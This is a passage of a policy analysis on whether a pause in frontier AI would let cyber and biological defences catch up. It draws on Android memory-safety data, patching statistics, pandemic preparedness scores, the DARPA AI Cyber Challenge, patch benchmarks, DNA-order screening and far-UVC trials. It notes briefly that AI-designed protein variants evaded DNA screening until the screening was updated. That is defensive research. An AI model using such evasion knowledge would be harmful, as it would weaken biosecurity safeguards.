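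Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from the change of language, because there is no comparable version of Android that didn't make the change. Google also introduced better testing tools and memory protections in the same years. It argues that these can't explain the result alone, because other projects adopted them and saw no similar shift. The data on Rust support this. By late 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which engineers had found one potential memory-safety flaw, before release. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. One flaw is too few to calculate a reliable rate, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if the Rust code contained another 100 undiscovered flaws of this kind, its rate would still be about fifty times lower than the rate for C and C++.

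None of this needed frontier AI, and it would probably continue during a halt. Vander Stoep reports that Android's engineers have to reverse medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as similar changes in C++, and spend 25 per cent less time reviewing Rust. Because Rust saves work, a company has reason to keep using it even when security gets little public attention.

The transition is far from complete. Programmers added very little Rust to Android before 2023, and Rust did not match C++ until 2024. According to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade*, Google announced in April 2026 that it had added a Rust component to the Pixel 10's modem software, which also contains tens of megabytes of C and C++. Attackers can reach a modem remotely, and Google's researchers had already broken into one over the internet.

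### From the repair to the user

Safer software protects people only once they run it. ARY News' *42% of Android phones now vulnerable to malware, report warns* (2026) gives the share of phones on several Android versions in early 2026. Adding up these shares from the newest version down gives a rough adoption curve.

| Version | Released | Phones running it or a newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Android 16 | June 2025 | 7.5% |
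| Android 15 | Autumn 2024 | 26.8% |
| Android 13 | August 2022 | 57.9% |
| Android 12 | October 2021 | 69.3% |
| Android 11 | September 2020 | 83.0% |

If each Android version spreads at about the same speed, a new one takes around three years to reach half of all Android phones. An older phone can be reasonably safe while it receives security fixes, but Google no longer provides them for Android 12 and earlier. That leaves about 42 per cent of Android phones, more than a billion, without protection against newly found flaws. Many of their owners will be protected only when they buy another phone.

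Organisations fix flaws more quickly, but they are getting slower. The 2026 edition of the annual data breach study by Verizon, a telecoms company, covers more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop reports that they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to finish a fix rose from 32 to 43 days, which presumably excludes the many flaws that organisations never finished fixing. Even in well-run programmes, according to CISO Platform, 60 to 70 per cent of cases were still open after a week.

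The most likely cause is that organisations had more flaws to fix but no more capacity to fix them. The median organisation had 16 of the listed flaws to fix, up from 11. Multiplying those numbers by the shares fixed gives about four fixed flaws in both years. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall average, but it suggests that organisations were fixing as many flaws as before while more were left waiting. Some of the data came from Tenable, which sells tools for managing this work and benefits if customers find the numbers alarming.

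Attackers have become much faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 the first attack came an average of 63 days after a fix was released. By 2024 it came an average of one day before the fix, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 average at about seven days before.

This average covers only the flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security firm Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, and estimated that attackers exploited 0.8 per cent of disclosed flaws. Fixes also help when they arrive after attacks have begun. At least two groups attacked flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the 2025 fix came out, and three more did so afterwards. An organisation could still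 have kept out the later three by installing the fix promptly, but to stop the earlier groups it would have needed defences that don't depend on knowing about the flaw, such as keeping the server off the public internet.

### How these times compare with the adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer for cyber is about six months, and the table shows the head start that each kind of defence would therefore need.

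| Defence | Time needed | Head start required |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixing a flaw that attackers already use (median organisation) | 43 days | None |
| Halving the memory-safety flaws found each year in Android | About 2 years | 18 months |
| Finding and fixing half the flaws in unchanged code | 2.9 years | 29 months |
| Getting a new version of Android onto half of all phones | About 3 years | 30 months |
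| Cutting the memory-safety share in Android from 76% to below 20% | 6 years | 66 months |

Only the first of these fits within the buffer, and it depends on someone having already found the flaw and written the fix. At the average rate that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, six months would remove about 11 per cent of the flaws in unchanged code, a five-year halt in frontier AI would remove 70 per cent, and a ten-year halt 91 per cent.

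But a halt in AI would not stop companies from adding features to their software. If they kept writing code as they do now, the number of flaws would stay about the same or grow. Security improves over time because programmers change how they write new code and because old equipment is replaced.

The fall in risk would also be smaller than the fall in flaws, because an attacker may need only one. Removing 2 per cent of flaws a month is therefore not directly comparable to removing the 0.17 per cent of later hazard a month that would justify a pause at the start of Gan's scenario. If a power company's network has ten ways in and engineers close seven, an attacker who can find any of the other three will still get in. Removing most of the flaws helps more when it forces attackers to search for longer, or when a serious attack requires several flaws in a row. Google found that most attacks of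 this kind on Android used at least one memory-safety flaw.

### Whether AI has ended the old trends

These lifetimes depend on how quickly people found flaws with the tools of their day. Stronger models may find in a week what human experts missed for ten years. If so, old code may have looked safe only because searching it was tedious, and Google's factor of 3.4 to 7.4 would overstate how much safer it is. PHP, whose flaws forced the website shutdowns of October 2026, had an average flaw lifetime of 7.9 years in the earlier data, so it probably had many old flaws left to find.

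AI does not explain the worsening record on patching. Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to CPO Magazine, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that this was before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. The surge is more dangerous because organisations were already falling behind.

*Fuzzing*, an earlier form of automated bug-finding, gives some idea of what to expect. It feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and powerful free tools for it came into wide use around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues reasoned that fuzzing would first uncover many very old flaws, raising the average age at repair, and then catch new ones early, lowering it. They saw neither change in Linux. Memory-safety flaws, which fuzzing is best suited to find, followed the same trend as the rest.

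Fuzzing was still useful. One tool alone had led to more than 3,000 repairs in Linux, most of which never received an official vulnerability number and so did not appear in the data. But fuzzing didn't find all the old flaws. Researchers found a batch in 2017 in the code that handles USB devices and another in 2019, and a different team then found more with a new method. Code that looks clean may only have been searched by methods that miss its flaws. AI could follow the same pattern, with each new model finding flaws that the last one missed, for as long as models improve. During a halt, the same models would search the same code repeatedly and eventually find few new flaws.

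Much faster discovery could even make a changing product safer. In the earlier example, a program that gains 100 flaws a year holds about 410. If AI found flaws ten times as fast and developers repaired each one as quickly as before, the average lifetime of a flaw would fall from 4.1 years to about five months, and the number of flaws would settle at 41. But developers would at first have to handle flaws at a rate of 1,000 a year instead of 100. Every repair would then have to reach organisations that have been finishing about four of the most urgent ones a year. Attackers can search with the same models and use what they find without anyone's approval.

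The move to memory-safe languages holds up best against this objection. No AI, however capable, can find a mistake that the language makes impossible. The old C and C++ code has no such guarantee, and Google's plan to leave it alone relies on its flaws becoming rare with age. If AI tools now find many of them, Android's count of memory-safety flaws could jump without the software getting worse. The age of the flaws would be more informative than their number. If AI is using up the stock of old flaws, the average age of flaws when they are fixed should rise sharply and then fall well below four years. Researchers looked for this pattern after fuzzing was introduced and did not find it.

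## Long-run measurements of biological preparedness

Governments have to keep rebuilding their defences against disease, which do not last as a software fix does. The laboratories, hospitals and vaccine plants that handle natural outbreaks would also have to handle one that somebody started with an AI model's help. These defences are much older than frontier AI, so countries' scores for them go back to 2010, and COVID-19 later tested those scores in nearly every country at once.

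### How countries get their scores

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to maintain the ability to detect, report and contain outbreaks. Each government assesses its own capacity every year and reports the results to the World Health Organization (WHO) through a questionnaire known as SPAR. The current version has 35 indicators in 15 groups, including laboratories, surveillance, emergency management and finance. Officials choose one of five levels for each indicator, and WHO multiplies the level by 20. According to *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19*, a score of 20 means that a country has not yet established the capacity, and 100 means that it can sustain it. Nearly every government takes part. Two WHO reports, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) and *Health Emergency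 Preparedness* (2026), count 194 submissions for 2023 and 195 in 2025, respectively.

Governments have an incentive to grade themselves generously, so in 2016 WHO added the voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE). According to *Joint External Evaluation*, the country first assesses itself, and then about 8 to 12 international experts spend a week questioning officials on 19 subjects and visiting sites.

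*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 cases in which a country had both kinds of score in the same year. Self-assessments averaged 13 points higher. The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023, perhaps because governments became more honest, but also because WHO rewrote the two sets of indicators to match more closely. The researchers all work for WHO, which runs both systems.

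Researchers outside government produce the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which rates 195 countries from public information. Inquirer's *Int'l Day of Epidemic Preparedness* reports that the 2021 edition used 37 indicators in six categories. The categories are prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the country's general exposure to biological risk, which includes political and economic weaknesses. The average country scored 38.9 out of 100 in 2021, essentially the same as in 2019.

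### Improvement that slowed and then stopped

*Temporal trends in African healthcare system capacities* (Sharma, Mahajan and Aalinkeel, 2026) gives yearly averages of the self-assessments for Africa and the world, grouped into four broad abilities. WHO changed the questionnaire in 2018 and again in 2021, so the table shows the change in the world average only within each version.

| Ability | 2010 to 2017 | 2018 to 2020 | 2021 to 2023 |
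|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing outbreaks | +9.6 | +4.7 | 0.0 |
| Detecting them | +18.2 | +3.7 | −1.2 |
| Responding to them | +12.6 | +6.4 | −0.2 |
| Sustaining all this (law, money, staff) | +5.8 | +3.8 | +0.2 |
| Average of the four | +11.5 | +4.6 | −0.3 |

Detection improved fastest in the early years, and response improved fastest between 2018 and 2020, at about 3 points a year. The ability to sustain the other capacities improved slowest in the early years and was close to slowest between 2018 and 2020. After 2021 it was the only one of the four that rose, by only 0.2 points. The early figures are the least reliable, because governments were slow to start reporting and nobody checked their answers until 2016. The average also fell by 5 points between 2016 and 2017, which is faster than any real health system changes.

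Comparing scores across versions of the questionnaire can mislead. Sharma and colleagues report that Africa's response score rose from 38 in 2018 to 60 in 2023, treating those years as one continuous series. But 8 of the 21 points appeared between 2020 and 2021, when the questions changed. The other 13 points are still a large gain, and Africa's score kept rising after 2021 while the world's did not.

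If self-assessments have become less generous, flat scores could hide real progress. A rough correction takes the world average and subtracts the gap that Bishowkarma and colleagues found. This gives about 55 points in 2016–2017 and 62 in 2022–2023, a gain of a little over 1 point a year. The correction assumes that the countries that volunteered for evaluation, more than half of them African, resemble the rest.

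Uganda is one of the few countries with two detailed assessments several years apart. *Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan* reports that Uganda's overall score rose from 50 per cent in 2017 to 60 per cent in 2021. Of 49 indicators, 17 improved, 31 stayed the same and one got worse. Uganda carried out the second assessment itself, so part of the rise may be due to more generous scoring.

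Gains do not reliably last either. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) found that, of 185 countries, 48 reported higher emergency management capacity in 2023 than in 2022 and 54 reported lower capacity. In WHO's Western Pacific region, the average over all capacities rose from 68 in 2021 to 72 in 2022, then fell to 66. A world average that barely moves therefore hides gains and losses in many individual countries.

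### Did the scores predict anything in the pandemic?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with better preparedness scores tended to report more deaths, contrary to expectation. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both measures with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the external evaluations, on a scale where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect match. The United States had the highest GHS score in the world and one of the worst death rates among rich countries. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most of the published tests.

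Some of this was due to timing, because the virus reached well-connected countries first and those countries tend to score well. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and the UK for longer. The correlation between score and death rate was +0.52 early on and had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021, after vaccines had arrived, it was −0.55, meaning that countries with better scores tended to have lower death rates. But this is a small group of rich countries, and a correlation that changes sign within about a year is weak support for the index.

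Differences in counting matter more, because a well-prepared country tests more people and records more of its deaths, which makes it look worse. It also tends to have more old people, whom the virus was far more likely to kill. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both, comparing countries of similar income. Before any correction, a GHS score 10 points higher was associated with about 3 per cent more reported deaths after 300 days. After correcting for unrecorded deaths, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after also correcting for age, 10 per cent fewer. The margin of error on the last figure runs from no difference to 19.5 per cent fewer.

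In the same study, the external evaluations predicted deaths better than the index did. An overall score ten points higher was associated with 15 per cent fewer deaths, and a detection score ten points higher with 27 per cent fewer. These corrections are reasonable, and the uncorrected comparisons should carry little weight. The corrected result still depends on estimates of unrecorded deaths, which are least reliable in the countries with the worst records. A comparison between countries also cannot show that preparedness caused the difference.

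Self-assessments have a poorer record. *Learning from COVID-19*, a systematic review, concludes that a high SPAR score does not amount to effective crisis management. Self-assessments may work better for smaller outbreaks. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research on 2010–2016 in which scores 10 per cent higher were associated with 14 to 20 per cent fewer cross-border disease events. A possible explanation for both findings, which no study has tested directly, is that health officials can contain a small outbreak largely by themselves, whereas the result of a pandemic also depends on presidents, courts and public cooperation.

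A score therefore measures what a country has and has planned, and is much less informative about whether the country will use its resources and follow its plans. Even if the favourable evidence is right, progress has been slow. If 10 points on the external scale prevent 15 per cent of deaths, the 7 points that the world seems to have gained in six years would prevent about 11 per cent. An engineered pathogen could also behave very differently from the coronavirus, and no country's score has been tested against one.

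Timing the response to real outbreaks would measure preparedness better than capacity scores do. The "7-1-7" target asks a country to detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the authorities within 1 day and complete the first response within another 7 days. WHO has been studying whether 17 African countries could apply this target to past outbreaks. Such data would show delays that capacity scores miss. WHO's 2024 report records continuing delays in notifying and verifying outbreaks during 2023, when more governments than ever completed the self-assessment. Defences that run all the time, such as disinfecting indoor air, would depend less on people making the right decisions in a crisis.

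### How long a vaccine takes

Vaccines have a clearer measure of progress, the time from sequencing a virus to authorising a vaccine against it. Before 2020 the record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine of 1967. The first COVID-19 vaccine authorised after a full-scale trial took less than eleven months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Researchers inject messenger RNA (mRNA) into mice, whose cells make the protein it encodes |
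| 2005 | Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman show how to alter mRNA so that it provokes less inflammation |
| 2017 | Researchers studying MERS, a related disease, publish a way to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists' genome of the new virus becomes public |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine (day 65) |
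| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine (day 326) |

Developing a COVID-19 vaccine in 326 days depended on thirty years of mRNA research and on the luck that the virus was a coronavirus. Scientists had studied coronaviruses closely since the 2003 SARS outbreak and already knew which protein to target. By contrast, they have been looking for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s without success.

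In 2021 the G7 countries adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of the next pandemic threat. The 100 days start when the threat is declared rather than when the genome is published. WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, so by that measure the first vaccine took 307 days, about three times the target.

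Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of seeing the genome, so designing it instantly would hardly have changed the date of authorisation. Most of the time between the two went into trials, manufacturing and review. Cutting that time to 100 days requires regulators to accept a much smaller trial, which they could reasonably do only if researchers had already tested similar vaccines against related viruses in the years between outbreaks.

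The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) says that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it tracks have moved to a later stage of testing since the previous edition. Vaccines against Ebola and Rift Valley fever entered the second of the usual three trial phases, and an mpox vaccine entered the third. Vaccines are the best-funded part of the mission. Treatments are further behind, with few candidates reaching mid-stage trials.

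Nine African countries now have medicines regulators that meet WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning system, and manufacturers in South Africa and Senegal are expanding vaccine production. Spending on platform technologies, which developers can adapt to many diseases, rose by 21 per cent in 2024. Waiting could bring slow, useful gains like these, but their funding is unreliable.

### How preparedness decays

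Stockpiled supplies expire on a known schedule. In 2019 Canada closed an emergency warehouse in Regina and threw away 2 million N95 masks bought in 2009 that had expired in 2014. A year later it was competing with other countries for masks. The United States handed out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

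If a mask lasts five years, a government that wants to keep 100 million usable masks in stock must buy 20 million a year indefinitely, or pass the older ones to hospitals for daily use and replace them. Each purchase is easy to postpone because nobody notices the difference until an outbreak.

Staff numbers fall more gradually. Local health departments in the United States shrank by 16 per cent, from the equivalent of about 162,000 full-time employees in 2008 to 136,000 in 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic. Pandemic funding then paid for many new posts. In March 2025 the federal government moved to take back about $11 billion of that funding from state and local health bodies. Minnesota's health department laid off 170 people within about a week. Courts later blocked part of the cancellation.

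Governments can end research contracts even faster. In January 2025 the US government awarded Moderna $590 million to develop mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu, including H5N1 bird flu. In May it cancelled that award and an earlier one of $176 million. In August its biomedical research agency, BARDA, ended 22 mRNA projects. The Secretariat gives their listed value as $500 million, which is probably the most the contracts could have paid rather than money already promised.

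These decisions did so much damage because the field depends heavily on US funding. In 2024 the US government was the largest funder of research on all but three of the diseases the Secretariat tracks. Spending was already falling before the 2025 cuts, by 18 per cent for COVID-19 and 29 per cent for the other priority diseases. H5N1 had been spreading in animals since 2020, yet research on it received only about $50 million in 2024, roughly what research on SARS and MERS received before COVID-19. The Secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

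Obsolescence is a smaller problem here than in software. A good mask filters an engineered virus as well as a natural one, and an mRNA vaccine plant can switch to a new target. Stronger AI could still make existing defences inadequate, by helping someone design a virus that evades current vaccines or by enabling so many people to start outbreaks that health agencies can't handle them all. But for the past fifteen years, losses in preparedness have come almost entirely from expired supplies, budget cuts and staff leaving.

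### What has held preparedness back

Nearly all of this capacity passes the standstill test. None of the gains in the scores before 2021 needed frontier AI, and the mRNA vaccines came from decades of laboratory work. Existing AI already helps a little. WHO uses it to sort more than 500,000 articles on measures such as distancing and school closures, and the Secretariat describes tools that help design vaccines and track disease. A stronger model might help much more against a virus like HIV, where scientists still don't know what a vaccine should target, and that gain would be capability-driven. The model would help less against a virus they already understand, because trials would still take months.

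The main limits have been people and money. Resolve to Save Lives (2024), a health organisation that works with governments on epidemics, describes improving national preparedness as a slow, incremental process "with no shortcuts" and lists staff shortages among the reasons. The scores are consistent with this, since those for money, staff and law rose least in the early years, when all the others were rising quickly.

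International negotiations have been as slow. Countries negotiated for nearly three years before adopting the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, and they left out the hardest part, an annex on how they will share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result. A better AI model would not settle their dispute over who gets the vaccines. They missed the next deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and WHO now expects a decision at a special session in 2026 or at the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex.

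A halt in frontier AI would give governments more time to fix these things, but they also had time between 2009 and 2020 and let much of their capacity decline. Unlike the AI institutes, health agencies would not lose their reason for existing, because natural outbreaks would continue and fear of them would keep people willing to fund the work. That funding tends to go to whichever disease has broken out most recently. Research spending on mpox fell sharply in 2023, after the first global emergency had faded, and rose again in 2024, when WHO declared a second one.

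## Controlled tests of cyber and biological defences

Preparedness scores and counts of flaws show how a whole country or program has changed, but they rarely show how much one defence contributed. A controlled test can measure that contribution on a small scale, because the testers either know in advance what the defence should catch or can compare people who have it with people who don't.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

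The US military research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*. Many of them belong to the winning team, Team Atlanta, but they used the organisers' records, and members of two other teams checked part of the analysis.

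The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, including the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Most were new but based on old flaws, because the repair of a genuine old flaw might have been in a language model's training data. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems then ran unattended for about 143 hours.

Most of them looked for flaws both by fuzzing the programs with odd inputs and by having language models read the code and write inputs likely to break it. An input that triggered a flaw counted as proof that the flaw was real. A language model then proposed a change to the code to repair the flaw. The system rebuilt the program, tried the harmful input again and usually ran the program's own tests. If anything failed, the model received the error message and tried again.

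DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems repaired 12.

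In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 22 flaws and repaired 15, or 37 and 25 per cent of the total (DARPA, 2024). Part of the improvement in repairs came from a rule change. The final dropped the semifinal's requirement that a system prove a flaw itself before getting credit for repairing it. Stronger language models and another year of engineering presumably account for much of the rest, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

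A laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues gives a better estimate of what AI contributed to finding the flaws. They fuzzed the same programs without any language model and found 34 of the 63. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow complicated rules. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, about a third of the total. For 15 of those 22, the challenge had given the system a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search.

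The ranking depended largely on reliability. The systems that came second and third stopped scoring well partway through, probably because they ran out of disk space on Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Engineers could fix problems like these during a halt in frontier AI development. The second-placed system, built by the security firm Trail of Bits, also avoided the most expensive reasoning models.

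### What the repairs cost and how many were wrong

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per completed task, where a task could be proving a flaw, repairing one, judging a warning from another tool or linking related findings. This average understates the cost of repairs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That would pay for about 2,360 completed tasks at $152 each, but the teams made only 590 submissions once duplicates are removed, so the average probably includes many duplicates.

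Dividing the total by the 43 repaired flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. This is on the high side because seven teams were working on the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 on finding and repairing flaws and made 31 correct repairs, an average of about $3,300 each. Neither average includes two years of the developers' time.

Leaving out duplicates, the seven teams submitted 202 repairs, of which about 99 were correct. Two teams produced most of the errors, in bursts on one or two challenges. The two leading teams did better, but 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's repairs and 21 per cent of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Another team, Shellphish, got all 11 of its repairs right. It fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting, which may have helped, but it also attempted far fewer repairs than the leaders.

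A wrong repair can be worse than none if the developer believes it fixed the problem. Some of the wrong repairs stopped the crash and passed every automatic test but left the underlying mistake in place. Others changed what the program did or introduced a new flaw, and only an expert reading the code could tell.

The teams agreed to publish their systems, so defenders can use them without waiting for a stronger model. But a small group of volunteers may lack the money or the computer cluster to run one. The systems also rely on *harnesses*, small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests, and the organisers excluded five projects from scoring because those projects had none. In April 2026, eight months after the final, Georgia Tech (2026) announced that Team Atlanta was working with the Linux Foundation to make such systems easier to use. DARPA and ARPA-H offered the teams another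 $1.4 million, which they would receive in stages as infrastructure organisations adopted their tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

### Newer tests of AI-written repairs

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested the models of February 2026 on the same 63 flaws. The team used ten combinations of a model and a *coding agent*, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code. For each flaw, every combination received an input that triggered the flaw and had three attempts to write a repair that passed the automatic checks. The team then reviewed the results by hand.

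The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for a similar agent using a model from early 2025. The share of wrong repairs among those that passed the automatic checks fell from 38 to about 20 per cent. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of two or three repairs could be luck.

The team examined 145 wrong repairs. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behaviour, and the second most common was fixing a symptom but not its cause. For example, when a program wrote past the end of its memory because of a miscalculation, an agent might enlarge the memory without correcting the miscalculation.

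Software repair systems score lower on stricter tests. *PatchBench* (2026) checked whether each repair stopped the original attack, passed further security tests and preserved the program's intended behaviour. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original attack in 97.2 per cent of tasks but passed all the checks in 59.2 per cent. Team Atlanta's competition system passed all the checks in 48.4 per cent.

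Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old flaws from 84 projects and used the tests that the original developers wrote when they fixed them. One flaw was in a PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints. The function crashed on certain mixtures of types. A repair that rejects every mixture of numbers and text stops the crash and passes all the older tests, but it would break programs that use the mixtures PHP deliberately allows. The test that PHP's developers added catches this mistake.

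Le and colleagues found that newer models were better at stopping crashes but only marginally better at passing the developers' tests, a less encouraging result than Team Atlanta's. The developers' tests may sometimes be too strict, since another programmer could reasonably have chosen a different behaviour. But Le and colleagues also show that test conditions can easily inflate a score. Telling an agent how to build and test a C or C++ program raised its success at stopping crashes by about 20 per cent, and some agents with internet access looked up the published fix.

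These tests also help separate gains that can come with time alone from gains that depend on more capable models. In *PatchBench*, switching the OpenHands agent from GPT-5 to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of tasks solved from 42.3 to 58.2 per cent, a gain of about 16 points. Replacing OpenHands with Claude Code, while keeping the model Claude Opus 4.8, raised it from 47.9 to 56.8 per cent, a gain of about 9 points. Programmers can improve the agent software in this way with the models they already have.

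*Vul4Py* (2026) found a much larger effect from the software around the model in tests on 100 flaws in Python programs. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 4 correctly when given one attempt at each. OpenHands, using a model of the same class, repaired 41 because it could run the program, check which tests failed and revise its work. Only 2 of the 43 OpenHands repairs that passed the tests were wrong. The tests checked both that the attack failed and that the program still worked, so better tests may prevent many false repairs. However, the researchers gave every system the location of the fix, which made the task easier.

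Team Atlanta found another way to improve results without a new model. It had several agents write repairs for the same flaw, then had a model choose among them. Choosing from three repairs worked best on average, and the chosen repair was usually at least as good as the best single agent's.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order DNA made to their specification from commercial suppliers. Before making the DNA, many suppliers use software to compare the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software flags an order, staff can examine the sequence, ask what the customer wants it for and refuse to make it. Suppliers can screen and review orders this way without a frontier model.

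AI can still make screening software obsolete. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025, *Science*) worked with four DNA companies to test whether screening would recognise harmful proteins that AI design tools had altered. They used open-source protein-design software, so the threat did not depend on a frontier general-purpose model. The existing screening could not reliably detect the altered versions, and thousands got through, according to Microsoft's account of the study.

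The researchers and companies then updated the screening and put the new version into use. In a second trial it caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. The first trial's figure, "thousands", is a count, so it can't be compared directly with that percentage. The 97 per cent covers only the sequences most likely, according to computer predictions, to work as the natural protein does. The researchers did not establish how well the altered proteins would work in reality.

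The repair shows how a defence can improve during a halt. Researchers can test screening against existing design tools, correct its weaknesses and test it again. This approach may reach its limit with proteins that have no close natural relative. Experts quoted by the Science Media Centre consider predicting how dangerous such proteins are a significant future challenge, and better biological AI might help.

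Legal requirements to screen DNA orders have developed more slowly than screening software. In the United States, a 2023 executive order led to a federal framework that required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the framework. At the end of 2025, neither the United States nor Britain imposed a general legal duty on suppliers to screen, though Britain had voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed compulsory rules that December, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to them before they take effect.

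A laboratory with its own DNA-making machine can avoid suppliers. James Diggans, one of the paper's co-authors, says in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the 2023 order encouraged equipment makers to screen their customers. This screening was not required, and checking a buyer once does not show what the machine will later make.

### Cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light

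Ultraviolet light damages viruses and bacteria. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers usually aim them at the air near the ceiling. *Far-UVC* lamps use shorter wavelengths, usually 222 nanometres, and can shine on a whole room while people are in it if the dose stays within exposure limits. A lamp already installed would start working before anyone had identified a new pathogen, whereas a vaccine for COVID-19 took most of a year to develop.

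Far-UVC light has a very large effect on microbes in experiments. In one test in an occupied room, it removed live virus as effectively as replacing all the air 1,480 times an hour. The effect on illness could be much smaller, because people also catch infections in places without the lamps, such as corridors, cars and bedrooms, and some infections do not travel through the air.

Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) tested far-UVC lamps in Danish care homes from November 2024 to April 2025 (*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*). Ten homes continued as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and another had them in common rooms and residents' bedrooms. The researchers included 635 people and counted infections that needed hospital treatment.

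| Group | Residents | Infections per 10,000 resident-days | Change after adjusting for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 470 | 86.2 | – |
| Lamps in common rooms | 76 | 10.4 | 88% fewer (range 66% to 96% fewer) |
| Lamps in common rooms and bedrooms | 89 | 59.1 | 31% fewer (range 77% fewer to 107% more) |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. If the lamps caused the 88 per cent fall, the home with more of them should have done at least as well. The comparison effectively involves one home in each lamp group, and those homes were not chosen at random. The home with the best result, for example, cleaned its common rooms daily, while most others did so less often. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the results preliminary. Their affiliations include UV Medico, which makes the lamps, and they registered the trial only after it ended.

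A randomised trial in Australian care homes gives a more modest estimate. The rate of acute respiratory infections was 9 per cent lower with conventional ultraviolet lamps in common areas. In *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, the researchers Shoubridge and Rogers (2026) emphasise a significant reduction in infections over the whole trial. Michael Klompas of Harvard, quoted by Facilities Dive, thinks the evidence so far shows only a limited benefit from cleaning the air. Whole-room far-UVC might work better, but the Danish trial is too weak to show this.

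A Canadian trial may settle the question. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes how the researchers randomly give sections of care homes either far-UVC lamps or identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light. Neither residents nor researchers know which are which, and the trial compares infections over three years. The team first registered it in October 2021, and Research Nova Scotia (2023) later added $1.1 million in funding. The trial was still under way when Kristensen and colleagues wrote in 2026, so testing whether this defence works has already taken about five years.

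If it works, installation will be a large job. The Danish home with lamps only in common rooms needed 30 lamps for 76 residents, and the one with lamps in bedrooms needed 96 for 89. The researchers had to model each room to keep the light within safety limits. They also monitored ozone, a harmful gas that the lamps can produce. In early measurements, levels were too low for their instrument to detect, but most earlier evidence comes from small, empty rooms. During the trial, they found that a few lamps had been unplugged.

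### Finding new outbreaks in sewage

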